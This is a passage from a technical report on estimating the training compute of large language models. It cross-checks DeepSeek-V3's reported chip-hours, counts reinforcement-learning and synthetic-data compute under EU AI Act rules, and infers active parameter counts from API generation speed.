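However, these figures are not independent. Zhao and colleagues state that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip at 250 billion FLOP per token. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a rounded rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. DeepSeek therefore probably calculated the total from the training speed rather than recording the hours the chips ran. If so, the total leaves out any interruptions, though the company says it never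 had to return to an earlier version of the model during the run.

The check can rule out some false claims. Anyone can count V3's active parameters from the published weights, and Nvidia publishes the H800's peak speed. Even at peak 8-bit speed, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 460,000 H800 hours, so a claim that training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 300,000 hours would have to be false.

But DeepSeek is the only source for both the token count and the hours. If it had halved both numbers, the implied utilisation would still be 35%. It could also have understated only the hours, and this check would not show it. If the run had taken 4 million hours, the utilisation would have been 23%, which is low but plausible.

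Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two methods cannot detect fraudulent reporting. Cloud companies' records could provide outside evidence when a developer rents its chips, but DeepSeek used its own cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews how governments regulate AI by compute and found that none had an independent technical way to verify the training compute developers report.

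Comparison with other models at least makes DeepSeek's hours credible. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) contrasts them with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's hours are 11.6 times DeepSeek's pretraining hours, and Llama's operation count is 11.5 times V3's, so both companies averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip. V3 took far fewer hours because it uses 37 billion parameters per token, compared with Llama's 405 billion, so DeepSeek's figure does not require unusually fast chips. Matching Meta's speed per chip despite the H800's slower links was still an engineering achievement, and the 8-bit arithmetic probably helped.

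### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek adds 119,000 chip-hours for extending the context length and 5,000 for post-training to the pretraining hours, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. DeepSeek states in its report that this covers only V3's official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

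*Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's training numbers, but doesn't settle the matter. *Olmo 3* criticizes reducing training costs to a single dollar figure, such as the $5.576 million given for DeepSeek's V3. It reports elapsed time for its own model instead, and points out that pretraining hours leave out the repeated experiments needed to find good settings for post-training.

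Training cost depends on the price per GPU-hour as well as the number of hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, only 10% below DeepSeek's total, but its predicted cost of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's figure. Most of the cost difference comes from the paper's lower price, which works out to about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

DeepSeek owned the cluster, so it paid no rent for the run. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network for 2,048 chips costs about $9 million, excluding the chips themselves, which is already more than the $5.6 million. Renting 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 an hour each would cost $36 million. The $5.6 million is a reasonable price for renting chips to repeat the run, but it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent to develop V3.

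Nor does it provide another check on the compute. Dividing $5.576 million by $2 only recovers the hours from which DeepSeek calculated it.

### Thomson's reported compute

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) applied the EU's hardware method to models developed at Thomson Reuters, the information company. They made the larger one, Thomson-1.0-Large, by continuing to train Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B, which has 17 billion active parameters. They estimate that this further training took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, excluding Alibaba's original training.

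They used a different utilisation for each stage, based on measurements from their smaller model: 85% for continued pretraining, 66% for training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning. The two reinforcement learning figures are uncertain by 17 and 19 percentage points. The total is 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given.

Chen and colleagues propose 6ND with the active parameters as an independent cross-check, but give only the formula and no result. For continued pretraining, they report a budget of 200 billion tokens:

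6 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.0 × 10²² FLOP

Their hardware estimate for the same stage is 2.5 × 10²³, about twelve times as much. If the token count is right, the utilisation was about 7%, not 85%.

DeepSeek's training speed also suggests that 85% is wrong. Thomson's run used 128 Nvidia B200 chips for 1.02 million seconds, so each chip processed about 1,530 tokens per second. Each of DeepSeek's H800s processed about 1,540 per second, although V3 has more than twice as many active parameters and the H800 has less than half the B200's peak speed.

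Using total instead of active parameters does not explain the gap. With all 397 billion parameters, 6ND gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but the 128 chips could have performed only 2.9 × 10²³ in that time, even at full speed. A more likely explanation is that the 85% is the share of time in which the chips were doing any work at all, which monitoring software commonly calls "GPU utilisation". A chip can be busy nearly all the time while performing a small fraction of its peak FLOP/s.

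Replacing the hardware figure for continued pretraining with the operation count lowers the total from 4.6 × 10²³ to about 2.3 × 10²³. This is close to the result for a flat 30%, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the other stages may have similar errors. Both totals are far below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

### How to read a disagreement

The easiest way to compare the two methods is to calculate the utilisation they imply together, by dividing 6ND by the number of operations the chips could have performed at their 16-bit peak.

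| Training run | 6ND (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million H100 | 341 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million H800 | 343 | 35% |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 million H200 | 292 | 29% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.38 million H100 | 236 | 24% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large, continued pretraining | 2.0 × 10²² | 36,000 B200 | 156 | 7% |

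The figures for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens, also come from *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

An implied utilisation above 100% means at least one input is wrong. For example, counting all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would give about 630%. A result between 60% and 100% is possible in principle but suspect. The developer may have left out some chip-hours, or trained in 8-bit numbers while the estimator used the 16-bit peak.

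A result below 20% usually means the chips spent much of their time idle or on work that the token count leaves out, such as generating the answers a model learns from in reinforcement learning. The estimator may also have used a peak chip speed that assumes sparsity, or the training software may have run inefficiently.

This check matters most when the developer publishes chip-hours but no token count. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 5 billion active parameters. At the usual utilisation of 30–50%, the run would have taken 2.2 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with so few active parameters would need 75 to 125 trillion training tokens to reach that total, well above the tens of trillions typical of leading models. The utilisation was probably lower, or much of the time went into reinforcement learning.

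One of the European Commission's examples has the same problem. It assumes 50% utilisation for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained for 370,000 H100 hours, and obtains 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 6ND formula, using that much compute would require about 110 trillion training tokens.

The more trustworthy method depends on what information the estimator has. Epoch AI prefers counting operations, which suits outsiders, but Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, who can ask a developer for its logs. The hardware method works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design, although it can't separate two jobs that share a chip.

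Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree within a factor of 2, even when some inputs are guesses. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 between a developer's own two estimates as evidence that the developer was breaking the reporting rules. The two estimates for Thomson's continued pretraining differ by more than that, but the published total uses the higher one. A developer trying to stay under a threshold would have reason to publish the lower one, so a mistaken utilisation figure is a better explanation than concealment.

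## Adding the compute spent outside pretraining

The calculations so far cover pretraining, which made up nearly all the training compute of most language models released before late 2024. Developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), so an estimate that ignored post-training was only about 1% too low. Post-training became more important with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. From around September 2024, developers could gain at least as much by tripling post-training compute as by tripling pretraining compute. For a recent model, applying 6ND to the pretraining tokens therefore gives only a lower limit on total training compute.

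### Counting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOP. Learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, or 6N. Many developers also run each answer through a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and penalise the new model for drifting too far from it. That takes another forward pass, or 2N. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, add these up:

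reinforcement learning compute ≈ (2N + 2N + 6N) × tokens = 10N × tokens

The token count includes the prompt once for each answer. Without a reference model, the factor is 8, as in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026).

For a model with 37 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V3, a trillion such tokens would take:

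10 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The compute for these trillion tokens is about 11% of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used in V3's pretraining. That is higher than their 7% share of V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens because each takes 10N FLOP instead of 6N.

If a developer doesn't publish the number of tokens, an estimator can sometimes calculate it from the training settings. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* describes a run of 50 steps with 128 problems per step, eight answers per problem and an average of 4,200 tokens per answer, or 215 million tokens in total. The model has about 7 billion parameters, so at 8N per token the run took 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Before that, the model had trained on worked examples, which took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the usual 6N per token.

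Developers often generate more tokens than they train on. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts 2N FLOP for every token generated and 6N for every token used in an update. Suppose a developer generates four trillion tokens and trains on one trillion of them, without a reference model. The total is 4 × 2N + 6N = 14N per token kept, or 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP for a model with 37 billion active parameters. Counting only the trillion tokens kept, at 2N + 6N = 8N each, would give 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

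Scoring the answers may also take compute. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often check them, but for other tasks developers may use a reward model, a neural network that grades answers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) adds the reward model's parameters to N when it calculates the compute used for generation. A reward model as large as the model in training would add 2N per token.

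All these factors leave out attention between tokens, which matters more here than in pretraining because reasoning models write long answers. With V3's dimensions, attention would more than double the compute per token in a sequence of 32,000 tokens, and the trillion tokens in the example above would take nearly 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Why generation takes so much chip time

Generation accounts for 2N of the 10N, or 20% of the FLOP, but usually for a larger share of the time the chips spend on reinforcement learning. A model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the active parameters from memory but do only two operations per parameter for each answer in the batch, so they spend much of their time waiting for memory. When the model learns from a finished answer, the chips can process thousands of its tokens together, so they do more operations for each parameter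 they read.

Larger batches help, but the server has to store intermediate results for every earlier token of every answer, so fewer answers fit in memory when they are long. Answers also differ in length, so some chips may sit idle until the longest ones finish.

Suppose the chips run at 5% utilisation during generation and 35% during the rest of the work. Generation then takes 64% of the chip time, and the average utilisation is 16%. Applying 35% to all the chip-hours would overstate the compute by a factor of 2.2. These utilisations are illustrative, but they show why the hardware method needs a separate figure for reinforcement learning, as in the Thomson estimate.

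### How much developers spend on post-training

Few developers publish the share of compute that goes into post-training, and they don't measure it in the same way.

DeepSeek reports that post-training took 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also states that V3 acquired some of its reasoning ability by distillation from DeepSeek's R1 series. The 5,000 hours almost certainly exclude the training of those models, so they understate the compute behind V3's post-training.

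*Olmo 3* reports that post-training took about nine of the project's roughly 56 days, or 16% of the time. Those nine days include repeated runs of each stage, which the developers used to find the best settings. In one stage they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 chip-hours. If the released model came from only one of the four runs, three quarters of those hours went into discarded runs.

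For DeepSeek-R1, Erben and colleagues cite an outside estimate that about 20% of the compute budget went into post-training. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, the same as V3, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). If V3's pretraining makes up the other 80%, the post-training took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. That would be enough for 2.2 trillion tokens at 10N FLOP each, or 220 million answers of 10,000 tokens. A count of R1's training steps and answers would be better evidence than this second-hand estimate.

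The largest reported share of compute outside pretraining is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*, the company ran this stage on its cluster of 200,000 chips at the scale of pretraining. Taken literally, that would make reinforcement learning about half of the total training compute.

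Musk's account is harder to use. According to R&D World, Musk said at the launch that training had increased tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. If Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3, and reinforcement learning compute rose from a tenth of pretraining compute to the same amount, total compute would have grown by a factor of only 1.8. The second tenfold increase therefore probably refers to reinforcement learning alone. xAI also claimed a sixfold gain in training efficiency, and a company that counts such gains as "compute" will report a larger increase than a count of operations would show.

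Small experiments suggest that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. Shen and colleagues trained chess models of different sizes, dividing the compute between pretraining on human games and reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the share of reinforcement learning in the runs that did best at solving a puzzle on the first attempt rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. When the model had 16 attempts, extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. Results from such small models are weak evidence of what a leading laboratory should spend, but they are a reason not to apply the share from an older run to a larger one.

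An estimator who uses a published share has to know whether it is a share of total compute or of pretraining compute. If post-training is 20% of total compute, dividing the pretraining figure by 0.8 raises the estimate by 25%. If it is 20% of pretraining compute, the estimate rises by 20%. The difference is small here but grows with the share. For example, post-training that uses 100% as much compute as pretraining makes up half of the total. For an undisclosed model, uncertainty about which share is meant widens the final range.

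### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. In September, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many tasks, including coding.

Epoch AI estimates that using the new reasoning techniques in post-training lets a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still reach the same performance. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the same $2 million of post-training with the new techniques could give similar results after only $20 million of pretraining. Epoch AI derived the factor of ten from limited data and warns that it depends on the benchmark.

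This shows that OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it would choose to. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could not scale up post-training fast enough to use as much compute as GPT-4.5 had. Reinforcement learning needs many suitable problems and many experiments, and the experiments take longer and cost more on a large model. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, so OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

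Epoch AI inferred all this from costs and incentives, without knowing GPT-5's parameter or token counts. The conclusion depends mainly on how far GPT-5's pretraining compute fell below GPT-4.5's total compute. If pretraining used a tenth of that total, post-training would have needed nine times as much compute as pretraining for GPT-5 to match GPT-4.5, far more than even xAI described for Grok 4. If it used half, post-training would have needed only as much compute as pretraining.

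Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the total. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but testing the prediction would require knowing the model's training compute, or at least its parameter and token counts.

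### Synthetic data, teachers, reused models and discarded runs

Two people who know every token count can still reach different totals if they disagree about what to include in a model's training. If another model wrote part of the training text, the total could include the compute used to generate that text and the compute used to train the model that wrote it. Epoch AI asks whether to count this compute when a small model is trained on a larger one's output, but doesn't settle the question. Including all of the teacher model's training can also count some compute twice. If the R1 model that taught V3 was itself built on V3's pretraining, adding all of R1's compute to V3's total would count that pretraining again.

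The European Union needed an answer because the duties in its AI Act depend on the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the source of the hardware formula in the previous section, tell developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. An annex applies this to particular cases:

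- **Synthetic data.** If the data are private, the developer counts the forward passes that generated them, including those for rejected text. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100. Generating publicly available data doesn't count, because such text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.
- **Teacher models.** The compute used to train a teacher does not count, but the teacher's forward passes do if it wrote private training data.
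- **Reused models.** If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the compute that produced those weights counts.
- **Discarded runs.** Experiments that contributed only through what the staff learned from them do not count. Nor do failed attempts at generating synthetic data, or safety tests and other evaluations.

The annex doesn't mention the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, but the general rule covers them. The annex excludes the training of separate reward models and the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory.

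Developers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The guidelines describe two, the hardware calculation and a count of operations such as 6ND. The true value behind a reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and a model slightly above the 10²⁵ threshold could be reported as below it. Leaving out post-training that makes up a fifth of the total would account for most of the allowed error.

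The Commission applies two thresholds, each with its own definition of training compute. A model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as "general-purpose" above 10²³ FLOP, and developers count only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, they use the broader total, which includes the compute spent generating synthetic data. Developers must estimate this total before pretraining begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, arguing that 10²⁵ covers too many older models.

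A company that modifies someone else's model is responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so very few companies would reach it.

These rules appear not to have changed in 2026. In May, the European Commission still offered the 18 July 2025 version of the guidelines on its website. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, which is probably a misprint. The EU amended the AI Act this year, but none of the changes Mondaq lists affects the compute thresholds. They concern matters such as high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps. Enforcement did change, as the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

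### How far the boundary moves the total

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and then uses 200 billion tokens for reinforcement learning. The developer used Llama 3.1 405B to generate two trillion tokens, included one trillion of them in the pretraining data, rejected the rest, and has kept all of this text private. An earlier pretraining run failed halfway through.

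| Item | FLOP | Running total | Counts towards the EU's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, at 10N per token | 1.6 × 10²² | 5.0 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic text the developer kept | 8.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic text it rejected | 8.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Failed pretraining run | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
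| Training of Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | No |

The total ranges from 4.8 × 10²³ to 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of more than 80, although every input is known exactly. The EU's figure would be 2.1 × 10²⁴, more than four times the pretraining compute. Most of the EU's figure comes from running the teacher, which has fifty times as many parameters as the student, so generating one trillion tokens with it takes more compute than training the student on ten trillion. If the developer published the synthetic text, that figure would drop to 5.0 × 10²³.

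The treatment of teachers also means that copying a model's weights adds far more to the compute total than copying its answers. If the developer had made the small model by cutting down Llama's weights, it would have to add the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama, which would put the small model far above the threshold.

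## Inferring active parameters from generation speed

If a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its training hardware, the speed of its API is one of the few remaining clues. A server must read parameters from memory to produce each token, so a model with fewer active parameters can generally generate text faster. An estimate that circulated online in early 2026 used generation speed to put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 100 billion active parameters. The method is rough because speed also depends on how the operator runs the model. DeepSeek-V3 and its update V3.1 have the same number of parameters but have run at about 21 tokens per second on one service and 117 on another.

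### Why memory limits decoding

Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes (TB) per second from memory and performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Suppose it runs Llama 3 70B, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte). To generate one token, it must read all 70 gigabytes (GB), which takes 21 milliseconds, and perform 2 × 70 billion FLOP, which takes 0.07 milliseconds. The chip therefore produces about 47 tokens per second and spends nearly all its time reading from memory.

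Operators make use of the idle arithmetic units by serving many users in one batch. In each step, the chip reads every parameter once and uses it to produce one token for each user. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time for a dense model on one chip as the larger of two quantities:

reading time = N × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2N × batch size ÷ peak FLOP/s

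On an H100 the two are equal at a batch of about 300 users. In smaller batches reading takes longer, so adding a user hardly slows the others down. This leads to the relation that speed-based estimates use:

bytes read per token ≈ effective bandwidth ÷ tokens per second

Here "tokens per second" is the speed one user sees. Dividing the result by the bytes per parameter gives the number of parameters.

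Specification sheets do not list the effective bandwidth, because large models run on several chips that spend some time waiting for one another. Anyone making the estimate has to work it out from open models on the same host, by multiplying each model's generation speed by the size of its active parameters in bytes.

### An estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

The early 2026 estimate used three open models on Google Vertex, a cloud service that runs models from many developers. They were DeepSeek V3.1, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

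| Model | Active parameters (billion) | Total parameters (billion) | Tokens per second | Effective bandwidth at 8 bits (TB/s) | Effective bandwidth at 4 bits (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37 | 671 | 117 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32 | 355 | 132 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | about 1,000 | 187 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The estimated effective bandwidth was 4.0–4.5 TB/s. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 43 tokens per second, so it would read between 4,000 ÷ 43 = 93 GB and 4,500 ÷ 43 = 105 GB per token.

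Converting this to a parameter count requires the number format, which Anthropic does not disclose. The model would have about 50 billion active parameters at 16 bits each, 100 billion at 8 bits, or 200 billion at 4 bits. The estimate's highest figure, 150 billion, corresponds to an average of about 5.3 bits per parameter, as in a model that stores its experts in 4 bits and everything else in longer formats.

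The estimate converted active to total parameters using ratios from open models, about 11 to 1 for GLM-4.7 and 31 to 1 for Kimi K2. In the 8-bit case, these ratios give a total of 1.05 to 3.27 trillion, below the 5.3 trillion from one estimate for the same model based on memorised facts. The ratios only reflect other developers' choices, and the speed of Opus doesn't support either one.

The calibration is also weaker than the narrow range of 4.0–4.5 TB/s suggests. DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.7 fit that range at 8 bits per parameter, but Kimi K2 fits only if its parameters average 5.3 to 6 bits. If Kimi K2's bandwidths at 4 and 8 bits are the limits, Opus would read 70 to 140 GB per token. All three models have 32 to 37 billion active parameters, so the estimate also assumes that the same bandwidth applies to a model about three times as large. Llama 3.3 70B gives some support for this. It is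 a dense model with twice as many active parameters as the others, and its speed of about 70 tokens per second on Vertex implies 4.9 TB/s at 8 bits.

### Active or total parameters

The calculation for Opus assumes that the server reads only the active parameters in each step. That is true of a mixture-of-experts model with one user. In a batch, different users' tokens go to different experts, and the server has to read every expert that at least one token needs. If each token uses one in *s* of the experts, chosen at random, Erdil gives the share of experts that a batch of *b* users needs as:

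1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ

DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of its 256 routed experts, so *s* is 32. The following table applies the formula to the V3 parameter counts given earlier.

| Users in the batch | Share of routed experts read | Parameters read per step (billion) | Multiple of the active count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 | 1 |
| 8 | 22% | 163 | 4.4 |
| 32 | 64% | 433 | 12 |
| 64 | 87% | 584 | 16 |
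| 256 | nearly 100% | 670 | 18 |

Measurements show the same pattern. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 needed 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 needed 95%. In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, *SlimWise* (2026) measured about 75% at a batch of 64 and nearly all experts at the largest batch tested.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argues for this reason that decoding speed depends on a model's total parameters and hardly at all on its active ones. Epoch AI also considers the total easier to guess from speed than the active count. The mechanism has good experimental support. *BASE* (2026) limited the number of experts that a batch could use and found that decoding time rose almost linearly with that number in three architectures.

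However, the bytes read don't fully explain how long a step takes. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) compared steps that process one token with steps that process several and therefore read more experts. The larger steps took less extra time than expected from the additional bytes, especially in Qwen3-235B, which has small experts.

The speeds on Vertex also don't fit the simplest form of Nesov's argument, in which total parameters alone set the speed. Kimi K2 has the most total parameters of the three reference models, but it was the fastest. It was 42% faster than GLM-4.7, which has the same number of active parameters and about a third as many total parameters. Llama 3.3 70B was slower than V3.1, despite having about a tenth as many total parameters.

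The likely reason is that operators put larger models on more chips. Each chip adds bandwidth as well as memory, so a model with ten times as many parameters need not take ten times as long to read. Reiner Pope, head of the chip company MatX, says in a 2026 lecture (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Reiner Pope*) that an operator who wants low costs fills the chips' memory with parameters and users' contexts, then reads all of it once per step. The time per step is then the chip's memory capacity divided by its bandwidth, whatever the model. Pope puts this at around 20 milliseconds for many generations of chips.

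An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all 80 GB of its memory, which corresponds to about 41 tokens per second. Opus 4.6 ran at 43, so a cheaply run model of almost any size could have produced that speed, provided the operator had enough chips to hold it.

In very large batches, arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights from memory, so generation speed again depends on the number of active parameters. Pope's formula puts the threshold at a batch size of about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters, or 5,400 users for V3. *SlimWise* found that batches usually stay below this threshold because users' contexts take up memory and answers need to be quick.

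Epoch AI offers a compromise, the "dense equivalent" size. This is the size of a dense model that would decode about as fast as a given mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI worked it out for GPT-4, using unofficial figures for its architecture. The model does as much arithmetic per token as a dense model of 275 billion parameters, but its memory reads match one of 1.8 trillion, its number of layers one of 400 billion and its network traffic one of 635 billion. Epoch AI gave memory a weight of one half and each of the last two a quarter, left out arithmetic, and obtained about 950 billion for fast decoding with short prompts. Its general formula is:

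dense equivalent = total parameters × (active experts)^0.63 ÷ (number of experts)^0.44

For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives about 220 billion parameters, six times the active count and a third of the total. The formula's weights are a judgement, so it is better for rough comparisons than for exact sizes.

The dispute matters for training compute because the N in 6ND is the active parameter count. Suppose speed depends on total bytes, and Opus and the reference models all use 8 bits. Opus then has 355 × 132 ÷ 43, or 1.1 trillion, total parameters if compared with GLM-4.7, and 1.8 trillion if compared with V3.1. Both totals lie within the original estimate's range, because multiplying the active count by a borrowed expert ratio amounts to the same calculation. But the active count now depends on that ratio. With 11 to 31 total parameters for each active one, it could be between 35 and 165 billion.

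### How operators choose the speed

Erdil's full model shows how widely an operator can vary the speed of a given model. It adds network delays to the time per step:

time per step = network delays + the larger of (bytes read ÷ combined bandwidth) and (FLOP ÷ combined FLOP/s)

Adding chips shortens the second part but not the first. The chips have to combine their results about four times per layer, and each exchange adds a fixed delay of roughly 11 microseconds, however little data they send. In a model with 126 layers, such as Llama 3.1 405B, these delays add up to more than 5 milliseconds per step. Even with infinitely fast memory, the model could not take more than about 180 steps per second.

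For each model, Erdil calculated the highest possible speed on H100s and a more economical speed based on how much customers seem willing to pay for faster answers.

| Model | Highest speed (tokens per second) | Economical speed (tokens per second) | Chips at the economical speed | Batch at the economical speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 215 | 116 | 54 | 247 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 122 | 61 | 8 | 58 |
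| GPT-4, 16-bit | 106 | 61 | 100 | 213 |

An estimator could not distinguish Llama 3.1 405B from GPT-4 by speed alone. Both have an economical speed of 61 tokens per second, although GPT-4 supposedly has more than four times as many total parameters and about a third fewer active ones.

Speeds vary even more across actual services. Erdil's economical speed for V3 almost matches the 117 tokens per second on Vertex, but DeepSeek's own service averaged only 20–22 tokens per second on H800 chips in early 2025, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Applying the Vertex bandwidth of 4.0–4.5 TB/s to that speed would give V3 about 200 billion active parameters, more than five times the true number.

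The speed that a user sees also reveals little about the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that when each user gets 50 tokens per second, one H100 produces 74 tokens per second in total. At the same speed per user, the total is 982 for the newer H200 (SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*) and 1,779 for the B300 (SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*). One B300 can therefore serve 24 times as many users as one H100 at the same speed.

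Even models on the same host may run on different hardware, since Google's cloud has both Nvidia chips and Google's own. In *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a forum post from 2026, Nesov suggests that Opus 4.0 and 4.1 were slow because Anthropic did not yet have enough of the Amazon chips those models were designed for. Nesov also guesses that Opus 4.8 shares its pretraining with Opus 4.0. If that is right, differences in speed between Opus versions may reflect chip supply more than model size.

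Anthropic sells the same model at two speeds. According to its documentation page *Fast mode*, customers could get up to 2.5 times the usual output speed from Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that this cost up to six times the standard price at launch. Anthropic now offers the option for Opus 5.5 and states that the model is the same at both speeds. Pope attributes such options mainly to smaller batches. At 2.5 times its measured speed, Opus 4.6 would produce about 107 tokens per second, and the bandwidth relation would give an estimate of 37–42 billion active parameters at 8 bits instead of about 100 billion.

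Erdil found that when operators serve dense models near their highest speed, the speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, this rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model, in line with the fastest services on Nvidia chips in 2024. Under this rule, a model that runs at half the speed of another would have four times as many parameters, compared with twice as many under the bandwidth relation.

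Applying the square-root rule to active parameters and comparing Opus with V3.1 and GLM-4.7 would give Opus 270 to 300 billion active parameters. That is probably too high, because network delays affect the faster reference models but matter little at Opus's 43 tokens per second. Higher memory bandwidth also has a limited effect in this range. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, estimates that speed scales with the cube root of bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth would raise the speed by only 26%.

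### Speculative decoding and number formats

Many operators use speculative decoding to produce several tokens each time the large model's parameters are read. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. It keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The rejection rule preserves the large model's output distribution, so customers cannot detect the technique from the quality of the answers.

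If the large model accepts each proposed token with probability *a*, and the draft model proposes *k* tokens at a time, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per step as:

(1 − aᵏ) ÷ (1 − a)

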